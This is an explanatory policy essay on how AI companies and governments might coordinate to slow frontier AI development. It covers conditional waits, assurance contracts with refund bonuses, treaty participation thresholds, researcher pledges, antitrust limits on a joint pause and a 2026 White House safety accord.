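Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days if there are six more generations of models before the point at which nobody could stop an AI from taking control. Häggström thinks this is almost worthless and wants Anthropic to stop unconditionally, because anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it. Over the same six generations, waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months.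 In the first essay, Amodei had written that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. So nearly all of the delay he considers valuable depends on the longer waits, which Anthropic will not do alone. The actual delay would probably be shorter than these figures, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait for permission to use the new one.

Short waits limit the damage from defection. If a rival never adopts the rule, Anthropic loses at most two weeks per generation, and if a rival adopts it and then quits, Anthropic can drop it the next day. Secret cheating is harder to deal with. The rule forbids a use of a model inside a company, which no satellite or customer can see, so it needs evaluators in every company it covers. The longer version raises a different worry because Amodei wants a "qualified agency" to be able to extend the wait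 substantially. The agency would decide for all American developers and compel them to comply, and they could leave only by moving abroad. Its discretion over the length of the wait would also bring it close to meeting the fourth test, the power to expand its own mandate, although its authority would stop at the national border.

### Doubts about the offer

The political scientist Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition drives companies to cut corners, but doubts that they can restrain themselves. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote the first essay, and his concern did not lead him to delay the sale. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf objects that bank supervisors matter because a government can impose serious penalties on the bank. This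 objection is strong if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, but weaker if they are in an assurance game, where evaluators could help without penalties.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, challenges the assumption that Anthropic needs to stay in front. Amodei argues that a company with good safety practices pushes its competitors to improve theirs, partly because recruits choose it for those practices, and that the effect is strongest for the leader. But he concedes that a company that is behind also has some of this influence. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic could have much of it without leading the race to superintelligence. If so, Anthropic would lose less by falling a little behind than its conditions imply, and it could offer more unconditionally.

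Amodei argues that competition with China limits how much American companies can slow down. In the first essay, he wrote that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian regimes, a passage that *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes at length. Suppose that American laboratories are six months ahead and drop to half speed, while Chinese laboratories continue at full speed. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after a year. Under Amodei's rule, the Americans would then return to full speed. The slowdown would last longer if Chinese laboratories depended on copying American models, since they would then slow down too.

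The limit protects the Americans from an outsider without anyone having to compel that outsider, but it offers the outsider nothing for joining. If Chinese developers slow down too, they preserve an American lead, and if they don't, they may catch up while the Americans hold back. Amodei also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported the Chinese commerce ministry's hostile response two days later. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), called it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had called it a "grave danger".

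Amodei said in December that a temporary halt to AI development could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but he questioned whether such an agreement could hold and preferred broader ways to slow development, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*.

### A ladder of agreements

Amodei describes a ladder of possible agreements between states, with bans on narrow uses, such as making biological weapons with AI, at the bottom and a limit on the speed of development at the top. Shultz reports that in a CBS interview, Amodei called a bioweapons ban the one treaty the United States and China could probably sign. In November, Amodei welcomed a new hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents.

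The lower rungs would probably hold, because neither government gains much by cheating on them. A state that secretly helped terrorists make a pathogen, for example, would endanger itself. For the same reason, these agreements do little to slow the race, much like the large but weak treaties in Barrett's model. At the top of the ladder, a government that cheated could gain a decisive lead, so the two governments would need far better verification than they have now. The lower rungs may still be worth agreeing on, since inspectors and officials who have handled a small agreement are better prepared for a larger one. But a government that keeps an agreement it had little reason to break has not shown much about whether it would keep one it would gain from breaking.

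Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests combining if-then and conditional commitments. The two countries would agree on warning signs in advance, and if one appeared, both would apply enforceable brakes. Neither would have to slow down today. But Wagman argues that restraint is rational for each side only if it is confident enough that the other is also constrained. The pact therefore depends on each government learning of warning signs in the other's laboratories, but the government that sees a sign first has the strongest reason to keep quiet.

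### Small steps that invite a return

The American psychologist Charles Osgood thought that a state could start reducing tension with a rival without any agreement. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he proposed "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction", or GRIT. One side announces a small concession in advance, explains that it is part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and carries it out on schedule where the other side can see it. It invites the other side to reciprocate but does not demand it. If the other side responds, the next step is larger. If the other side exploits the concession, the first side resists that move and then renews its invitation. Throughout, the first side keeps enough military strength to survive a betrayal.

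Reciprocal commitments on nuclear testing broke down once and later may have helped produce a treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing in November 1958 without a treaty, each on the understanding that the others would hold back. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in 1960. In September 1961, the Soviet Union resumed testing after preparing in secret, and exploded dozens of bombs in little over two months. The United States took two weeks to respond with an underground test. In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, responded warmly, and that August the three governments signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. Historians can't easily say how much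 the speech contributed, because the Cuban missile crisis eight months earlier had frightened both sides.

Anthropic's 14-day wait resembles a first step in Osgood's sequence. It is small, public and unilateral, and Amodei hopes that others will follow. But he paired his invitation to China with a request for tighter chip controls, so Beijing had little reason to see it as conciliatory. Osgood allowed a state to keep its defences, but he wanted each initiative to be clearly a move to reduce tension.

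GRIT is better suited to outsiders than most conditional schemes, because it starts with parties that have agreed to nothing. It also caps the loss from cheating or withdrawal at the size of the latest step. But it produces confidence, which is not enough in a single prisoner's dilemma. It is also slow, and a sequence that needs years to reach a limit on frontier training may not finish in time if Amodei is right about how fast AI is advancing.

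### Trade throttling

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not agree to pace AI development if doing so would keep it permanently in second place. The paper therefore recommends that the United States be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI progress to obtain a deal that constrains both sides. The most obvious way to throttle it is to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

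In the prisoner's dilemma, a credible threat of this kind can make pacing China's best choice whatever the United States does, which reassurance cannot do. If throttling took 3 points from China whenever it raced, China's payoff from racing alone would fall from 5 to 2, and its payoff from joint racing from 1 to −2. But the United States would still prefer to race, so its own promise to pace would need to be just as credible. A deal that bound only China would leave it pacing alone with a payoff of 0, an extreme version of the coin toss in the folk theorem.

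The threat also has to be conditional in both directions, with throttling if China races and none if it paces. Goldstein and Salib disagree here with Amodei, who wants to pursue coordination while "holding the line on export controls". If the controls stay whatever China does, they may slow China down, but they give it no reason to agree to anything. Yet a promise to lift them would be hard to believe, because many American officials want them for their own sake, and a later administration could bring them back. The threat may also weaken as China learns to make better chips.

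Throttling is the strongest of these mechanisms against an outsider, because the target does not have to consent. It can also discourage China from openly withdrawing, provided that China still depends on foreign supplies. Secret cheating would be as hard to detect as before, though a country with fewer chips would have fewer to hide. But throttling also concentrates power more than the other mechanisms do. The state that controls the chip supply would decide what counted as racing, impose the penalty itself, and could later add demands unrelated to pacing, such as trade concessions. For China, which could escape only by building its own supply chain, that state would already resemble a central authority. An agreement that also let China penalise American racing would be more balanced, but probably much harder to get through Congress.

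## Assurance contracts and participation thresholds

An assurance contract is a pledge that binds its signers only once a set number or share of parties, called the participation threshold, has signed. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter work this way, charging backers only if a project reaches its funding target. If AI developers each promise to slow down "once others do", they may all wait for someone else to start. An assurance contract would fix this weakness because everyone's obligation would begin at the same moment.

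*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) explains assurance contracts with the example of a town that needs a six-foot dike to stop a flood. A lower dike is useless. Each resident gains 900 if everyone helps to build it and 950 if the others build it alone, but loses 100 by working on a dike that too few others join. Residents may therefore stay at home because they expect the work to fail or because they expect others to do it. If the mayor starts work only when enough people have signed up, nobody risks losing 100, but residents can still gain 50 more by staying at home while others build the dike. If the mayor starts only when everyone has signed up, nobody can free ride (enjoy the dike without working on it) either.

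Even then, the town may flood. Residents who expect somebody else to stay away have no reason to sign, and even a small inconvenience, such as the walk to the town hall, is enough to keep them at home. Tabarrok's remedy is the dominant assurance contract, in which a sponsor pays a bonus to everyone who signed if too few people sign. The name comes from game theory, where a dominant choice is one that is best whatever the others do.

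### Five firms and a bonus

Suppose five firms would each value a joint pause at 10, and pausing would cost each 6. A sponsor, perhaps a foundation, promises to pay each signer 1 if the contract fails. The table gives one firm's payoffs.

| How many of the other four sign | If all five must sign | If four of five must sign |
|---|---|---|
| Four | sign 4, stay out 0 | sign 4, stay out 10 |
| Three | sign 1, stay out 0 | sign 4, stay out 0 |
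| Two or fewer | sign 1, stay out 0 | sign 1, stay out 0 |

If all five must sign, signing is better in every row, so all five sign and the pause begins. Without the bonus, every 1 in that column would be a 0. Then 27 of the 32 possible combinations of signers would be Nash equilibria, and only one of them would produce a pause. The bonus can be far smaller than the cost of pausing. It only has to exceed the cost of signing, such as legal fees or a fall in the share price, and if every firm reasons correctly, the sponsor never pays it.

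If four signatures are enough, a firm that expects the other four to sign does better by staying out, because it gets the benefit of 10 from the pause without slowing down. Four firms then sign. Tabarrok counts this as a success, since the dike protects everybody. In a race, however, the fifth firm would also be pulling ahead. If this reduced the value of the pause to 5 for the four that signed, each would lose 1 by pausing, so no firm would want to be the fourth signer. Three would sign, the contract would fail, and the sponsor would owe three bonuses.

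Tabarrok shows that signing is the best choice at any threshold if only signers can enjoy the result. Firms can't keep the benefits of a safer world from a rival that doesn't sign, but they could penalise that rival. A penalty of 7 on any firm that stays out of a pause would cut its payoff from 10 to 3, less than the 4 it would get by signing. But somebody would have to impose that penalty, and avoiding an enforcer was much of the contract's appeal.

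Requiring all five signatures prevents free riding but gives every firm a veto. A firm that expects to win the race might value a pause at only 3. It would lose 3 by adding the last signature, so it would refuse, and its rivals would get a bonus of 1 each instead of a pause. Even for a firm that wants the pause, signing is dominant only if the terms are final, because otherwise the firm could use its veto to bargain. The other four would get 4 each from a pause but only the bonus of 1 each without it, so the firm could demand payments of almost 3 from each, or almost 12 in total.

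The sponsor also has to guess how much each firm values the pause. Tabarrok considers a sponsor who knows only that people's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and finds that the most profitable contract succeeds only about half the time. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* gives this kind of uncertainty as the main reason such contracts would seldom raise much money. It helps that frontier developers are few and well known, but an outsider can't easily tell which of them privately expect to win.

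Once the pause starts, the contract gives signers no reason to keep pausing. A firm that secretly resumes training saves 6 while the others hold back, so the prisoner's dilemma returns. Tabarrok assumes that somebody can enforce the contract. That assumption is reasonable for money, which a sponsor can collect on the first day, but a pause requires firms to keep holding back for months.

The contract can do more to deter a firm from leaving openly. If the threshold of five applies throughout the pause, one firm's departure releases the other four. The leaver's payoff then drops from 4 to 0 instead of rising to 10. This deters leaving only if the other four would resume and the leaver couldn't get far ahead before they did.

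### Laboratory tests

Refund bonuses have worked fairly well in the laboratory. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, asked groups of ten Purdue University students to fund projects with experimental dollars, 50 of which were worth one real dollar. A project succeeded if the group pledged 300 within two minutes. Each student then received a private value between 20 and 100 for the project, whether or not they had contributed. Everyone could see the pledges as they came in. If a project failed, contributors got their money back and, under some rules, a bonus.

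| Bonus after a failure | Projects that succeeded | Average shortfall when a project failed | Average cost of bonuses per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 of 170 (43.5%) | 86 | 0 |
| 20% of any pledge | 133 of 220 (60.5%) | 29 | 21 |
| 20% of pledges in the first minute | 154 of 230 (67.0%) | 50 | 13 |

Both bonuses raised the success rate by more than chance would explain, but the difference between them could be chance. The early bonus's clearer advantage was its lower cost. When students could earn a bonus at any time, many waited until the last few seconds, and some projects failed because the final pledges came too late or fell short. The size of the bonus also seems to matter. In a smaller test, an early bonus of 10 percent produced a success rate of 49 percent, not much better than with no bonus. An earlier experiment, *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas,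 2017), found that people responded to bonuses as the theory predicts, though with systematic deviations.

In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok presents these results as a challenge to Paul Samuelson, who concluded in 1954 that no decentralised system of prices could supply the right amount of a public good. The experiments show that a private sponsor can raise contributions. But the researchers made every project worth more than it cost, and a third still failed under the best rule. The students couldn't take back a pledge, so the experiments didn't test whether a firm would sign and then cheat. The students earned about $26 each, so it is hard to say how a company with billions at stake would behave.

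### Thresholds in real agreements

Treaties often have participation thresholds, usually without a bonus. Governments agreed in 1987 that the Montreal Protocol would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven parties had ratified it and those parties accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it covered. Small countries could not bring it into force alone, but it did not require any particular country to ratify. Enough parties ratified, and the protocol took effect on schedule.

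The protocol's trade restrictions served the same purpose as the penalty in the five-firm example. Within a year, members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members, so a country that stayed out lost part of its market. The protocol now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations. When governments extended it to another group of chemicals in the Kigali Amendment of 2016, they set thresholds of 20 ratifications for the amendment and 70 for its trade restrictions, which are due to begin in 2033.

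Developers could copy the Montreal Protocol's double threshold, for example by starting a pause once at least four firms that together hold two-thirds of frontier compute have signed. But leaving a third of the market outside an AI agreement would be a bigger problem than it was for the protocol. Damage to the ozone layer depends on total emissions, so partial participation gave partial protection, whereas a single outsider could win an AI race. The protocol also became cheaper to comply with as chemical companies developed substitutes, while firms may give up more by pausing as they get closer to winning.

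The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions and takes effect 180 days after 44 listed states have ratified it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, these are the members of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, that had nuclear power or research reactors. India, one of the 44, objected from the start to a clause that prevented the treaty from taking effect without its ratification.

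Thirty years later, nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, and that India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023. Tonga recently became the 179th country to ratify, but ratifications by countries outside the 44 cannot bring the treaty into force.

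Even so, countries have carried out fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. It is hard to know how much of this restraint comes from the treaty, because the major nuclear powers had already tested a great deal and each had reason not to provoke the others. The restraint is also fragile, as both the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing in late 2025. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2026) notes that even if the treaty were in force, a party could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

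The National Popular Vote compact is an agreement among American states that takes effect only once its members have enough electoral votes to decide a presidential election by themselves. A candidate needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes to win, and nearly all states give theirs to the candidate who wins the state. Members of the compact promise to give theirs to the winner of the national vote instead, once they hold 270 between them. The remaining states could not then undo the result by staying out.

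Maryland became the first member of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact in 2007, and Virginia's governor signed it into law in April 2026 (Lopez 2026, *Virginia joins a national effort*). National Popular Vote, the campaign behind the compact, counts 19 members (18 states and the District of Columbia) with 222 electoral votes, 48 short of the 270 needed for it to take effect (*One Plausible Path to Getting the Additional 48 Electoral Votes*). All the members usually vote Democratic. A state that does well under the present rules has little reason to join, however many others have.

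Two details of the compact would suit an AI agreement. It applies in an election year only if its members hold a majority of electoral votes on 20 July, so the threshold applies anew at each election. And a state that withdraws in the last six months of a president's term remains bound until the next term begins, so it cannot leave once it sees that the result will go against it. A pause among firms could have a similar notice period, but the compact's members are bound by state laws that courts can apply, while rival firms in different countries have no common court.

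### Pledges by researchers and marchers

Individuals can also sign assurance contracts. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted online in May 2026, proposes one for the staff of frontier labs. Each signer would promise to stop working on more capable models for at least K months if at least N employees at each frontier lab signed the same pledge. The proposal leaves K and N open and suggests a survey of what researchers would accept. Its provisional list of labs is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signers could keep the pledge by taking leave, walking out against company policy, or coming to work and doing only safety research.

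Signers would give their real names and prove where they worked. A website would keep the names secret until the pledge took effect, but would publish a running total for each lab under a code such as "Org. A". The author argued that governments would learn more from even an unfinished count than from an open letter, because the count would show how many researchers were ready to take a personal risk. Signers could revoke their pledges, and would have to do so if they changed employer.

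The author acknowledged several barriers. Signers might lose their jobs, and some could not afford to go without pay. A researcher dismissed while on an American H-1B work visa would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might face trouble with the government as well as with their employers. The author had also found no entirely safe way to confirm that somebody works at a lab without the lab finding out.

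The pledge offers no bonus to offset these risks. A researcher who signs a pledge that fails has gained nothing and may have left evidence of disloyalty, so anyone who doubts that the others will sign does better to wait. Tabarrok's example of the walk to the town hall has the same problem, but the risks here are much greater. Requiring N signatures from every lab makes success even less likely, because staff at one lab, perhaps one in Hangzhou, can block the pledge for all the others. If the requirement covered only American labs, Chinese labs could catch up during the walk-out.

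A commenter on the proposal argued that if progress depends mostly on computing power and data, a walk-out by researchers may not slow it much. The commenter also estimated that the labs they trusted least were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need the staff of xAI to take part. The author replied that labs still needed their researchers, but conceded that a walk-out might not matter for much longer. It would probably matter less today, since AI systems now write most of the leading labs' code. The July petition on pacing shows that many lab employees will sign a request, but it did not ask them to stop work.

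Campaigners have applied the same idea to street protest. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, asks people to pledge to march in Washington for a treaty banning superintelligence. The organisers will schedule the march only if 100,000 people pledge, and aim to give at least a month's notice. By the end of May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was still inviting people to pledge in August.

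In *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*, the designer of the pledge page defended the high threshold, arguing that a small protest might achieve nothing, whereas 100,000 people would show politicians that the concern is not fringe. A commenter preferred to start with 10,000 people in San Francisco and build up, citing the 2011 Moscow protests, which grew after a large first rally. The designer replied that the first Moscow rally had already drawn at least 50,000 people, and that people would tire of repeated requests. Another commenter found it hard to promise to attend on an unknown date. Pledging takes about 30 seconds, so some who pledge might not come, and the organisers would find out only on the day.

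A much lower threshold can work if people mainly want safety in numbers. *You should come to the AI protest* advises lab employees to attend a protest if colleagues come too, because if ten of them attend, the story will be about "employees attending" and not about any one person. Ten colleagues can arrange this themselves and see at the protest whether everyone came.

### Who counts the signatures

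Larger schemes need somebody to keep the signatures and announce when enough parties have signed. The Secretary-General of the United Nations does this for the Montreal Protocol and the Test-Ban Treaty. The role carries little power, because ratifications are public and anyone can count them. The National Popular Vote compact has no such keeper. Instead, the governors of member states notify the other states when their own state joins or leaves, and when the compact takes effect. Five firms that signed in public could also notify one another directly.

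A secret list gives its keeper much more power. Whoever ran the researchers' pledge would know which employees of each lab were ready to walk out, and employers and intelligence agencies would want that information. Outsiders couldn't check the totals, so if the keeper exaggerated them, signers would find out only when the names came out, after some had already walked out. If the keeper understated them, the pledge might never take effect and nobody would know why. Even an honest keeper can get the count wrong. One commenter on the march pledge admitted entering the same name and email address twice and wondered whether the system had counted both.

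*A Smarter Kickstarter (with Alex Tabarrok)* suggests combining dominant assurance contracts with smart contracts, programs that run on a shared ledger and carry out their terms automatically, so that signers can rely less on trusting a stranger. Such a program could count signatures, hold the bonus money and pay it out on time. It couldn't verify that a signer works at DeepSeek or that a firm has stopped training. Someone would have to supply that information, and that person would have some of the power that the contract's keeper would otherwise hold.

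A keeper who only counts signatures wouldn't meet most of the tests for a central authority. It would determine for everyone whether enough firms had signed, but it couldn't compel a firm to sign or stop one from withdrawing before the pause began. The risk lies in the terms it has to interpret. Suppose a sixth firm catches up with the other five. If the keeper can decide that the contract now requires the sixth firm's signature, it can prevent a pause. It can also start one if it is allowed to remove a reluctant firm from the list.

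The keeper may also take on other work while signatures come in. Governments set up a preparatory commission for the Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows that by the end of 2025 the commission had certified 293 of a planned 321 monitoring stations for a treaty that is still not in force. The commission has not become a central authority, because it has no power to punish a state that tests. A keeper that held the firms' deposits and judged whether they had kept the pause would be closer to one. Firms could limit its discretion by writing the list of signers into the contract and requiring everyone's consent to change it, although that would give each firm another veto.

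## When companies agree to slow down: coordination or cartel

If five AI companies signed a contract to pause at the same time, none would have to wait for the others to pause first. But the contract might be illegal in the United States. Antitrust law protects competition, and an agreement among rivals to hold back products restricts output, which is how a cement cartel raises prices. The AI companies' motive may be quite different, but many cartels have claimed a good motive in court.

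There is also the political objection that if a few companies could jointly decide how fast everyone gets better AI, they would have some of the powers of a central authority without having been elected.

### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, applies it to a joint pause in AI development. A court would go through up to three steps:

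1. It asks whether the companies agreed on anything. A company that slows down by its own decision does not violate Section 1, even if its rivals then do the same.
2. It asks whether the agreement is illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever the reasons for it. Courts usually treat price-fixing and output restrictions this way.
3. If the agreement is not illegal per se, the court applies the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Most agreements between competitors get this treatment.

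On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying customers. They say the companies have already made an illegal agreement. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they point to the July petition on pacing and to 12 September, when Amodei published the first of his pacing essays and the leaders of the other three companies endorsed it. The subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself and that all of them may ask the government for rules, but they object to the "shortcut" of collective restraint, which they say makes their subscriptions less valuable.

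This evidence looks thin, because praising an essay is not a promise to slow down by any particular amount. A conditional commitment is riskier. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled an antitrust case against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupon inserts. Its chief executive had told analysts on a conference call that Valassis would end a price war if its main rival did too. The FTC alleged that the offer itself was unlawful, whether or not the rival accepted. Anthropic's offer to pause if others verifiably do has the same form, though a very different purpose.

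If a court found an agreement to pause, the companies would want to avoid the per se rule. They might cite *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). In that case, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because a sports league cannot exist unless competitors agree on some rules. But AI companies have sold their models for years without agreeing on a common pace, so they would struggle to argue that their product depends on one.

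Even under the rule of reason, safety is a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, so an industry could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition in its field was too dangerous. An AI company could say that customers will buy more AI if they trust it, which is at least an argument about competition. But its real argument would be that racing may cause a catastrophe, which is much closer to the engineers' argument.

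Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because the harm would fall mostly on people who never bought or sold anything. But a company's lawyers have to advise it before any court has decided. A company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal agencies don't.

### Four ways to organise a pause

The most developed plan for a joint pause is Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023), which starts with tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help develop biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops working on it and the other developers, once notified, stop working on similar models. The developers resume only after they have investigated the problem, taken precautions and reached agreed safety thresholds. During the pause they would also withhold related research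 and restrict access to similar models they already sell. Restricting existing customers' access is the part of the plan that most resembles an ordinary cartel.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each:

| Version | Who triggers the pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer, under public pressure | Low, since nobody has agreed to anything |
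| Collective agreement | Any signer whose model fails | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | An auditor that tests every signer's models | Lower than for a collective agreement, but still real |
| Legal requirement | A threshold written into law | Largely disappears |

The voluntary version would probably not hold because, as Alaga and Schuett concede, it depends by default on the developers' goodwill. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought that labs should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but agreeing with that principle does not commit anyone to pausing. When the non-profit Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused.

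A collective agreement would give each developer some assurance that the others would pause too, but companies could manipulate the trigger for a pause if they ran their own tests. A company that was falling behind could halt the leaders by reporting that its own model had failed, and a leader could avoid a pause by testing its model less rigorously. The agreement would also lack the enforcement that an assurance contract needs, because American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract that itself violates antitrust law. A company that kept to an illegal pause could not sue one that cheated.

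A shared auditor would make the trigger harder to manipulate, because one organisation would test every company. Each company would sign a separate contract with the auditor and none with its rivals. Felstead considers this more defensible, but one firm's failed test would still stop another firm's work. Lawyers call this arrangement a hub-and-spoke conspiracy if the rivals knowingly coordinate through the auditor.

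The shared auditor is also the private version most likely to become a central authority, because it would decide for all its clients and its contracts would let it halt their work. Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a result must be to count as a failure and how alike two models must be to count as similar. If the contracts left those judgements to the auditor, it could widen a pause without asking anyone. Its clients could cancel their contracts, but that is also the easiest way for a defector to escape a pause.

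A legal requirement solves the antitrust problem because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. It would also best deter domestic companies from cheating or withdrawing, since a regulator could inspect and fine them. But it would not bind foreign developers, and the state would acquire the power that the companies had been unable to share. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

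The private versions share a problem that better drafting cannot remove. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause credible (commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection) also prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. Inspection records that reassure a rival would be useful evidence for a plaintiff. If the signers also punished a company that refused to pause by persuading chip suppliers to stop selling to it, that company could sue them for organising a boycott. Companies can reduce their legal risk by making the pause vaguer and easier to leave, but then it is less likely to hold.

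### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from breaking into computer systems.
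2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026) summarised the message to the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei called the accord only "a start". The signers promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, and left open the possibility that Congress or regulators would later make the measures compulsory.

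In December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. By 31 December 2026 each is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to convene the board committee. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

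The accord mostly avoids the cartel problem because it does not commit anyone to slowing down. A company that hires an auditor is not restricting output, and rivals can usually set safety standards together without much legal risk. The risk would grow if companies used their regular meetings to agree on a common waiting period or a cap on training.

The government's role would not then protect the companies. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known and approved of their buying programme. The Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval could not give the companies immunity, which only Congress could grant. So if the White House invited six companies to agree on a speed limit, the subscribers now suing some of them could still sue over that agreement.

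Official backing makes a federal lawsuit less likely. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, so one of the people responsible for prosecuting an unlawful agreement is helping to supervise this one. But official backing also makes the companies' pledges less voluntary than they look, because a company might reasonably hesitate to leave an accord whose sponsors can investigate it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that the force had told the labs to report incidents and had warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

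The accord would do little against defectors. A signer that withdrew would face no set penalty, and outsiders, including Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer, have promised nothing. Auditors would have to catch secret cheating, and the companies choose and pay them. Karpf, writing before the accord about Amodei's similar plan for embedded evaluators, doubts that such people can stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn a fifth of what the staff beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs there, and if the company pays them equally well, they will depend on it. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. This is a good argument against letting companies choose their own auditors, though a common fund or random assignment could partly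 answer it.

### The dispute over an exemption

In the first pacing essay, Amodei wrote that the government need not join the companies' discussions but should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He argued that companies cannot design a common standard if their lawyers forbid them to discuss it. The request may have since become broader. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

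Altman replied to Amodei that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work on safety. He is right about much of that work, since a company can admit evaluators, publish its test results or delay its own models without consulting anyone. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But Altman's answer does not help with a binding limit on everyone's speed, for which the companies need each other's promises and which carries the greatest legal risk.

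Ferguson said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Critics who accuse the leading companies of "moat-digging" likewise suspect them of wanting rules that will keep newcomers out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for antitrust exemptions "a ruse". Karpf grants that Amodei is sincere but asks why the industry should set its own pace, since each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic.

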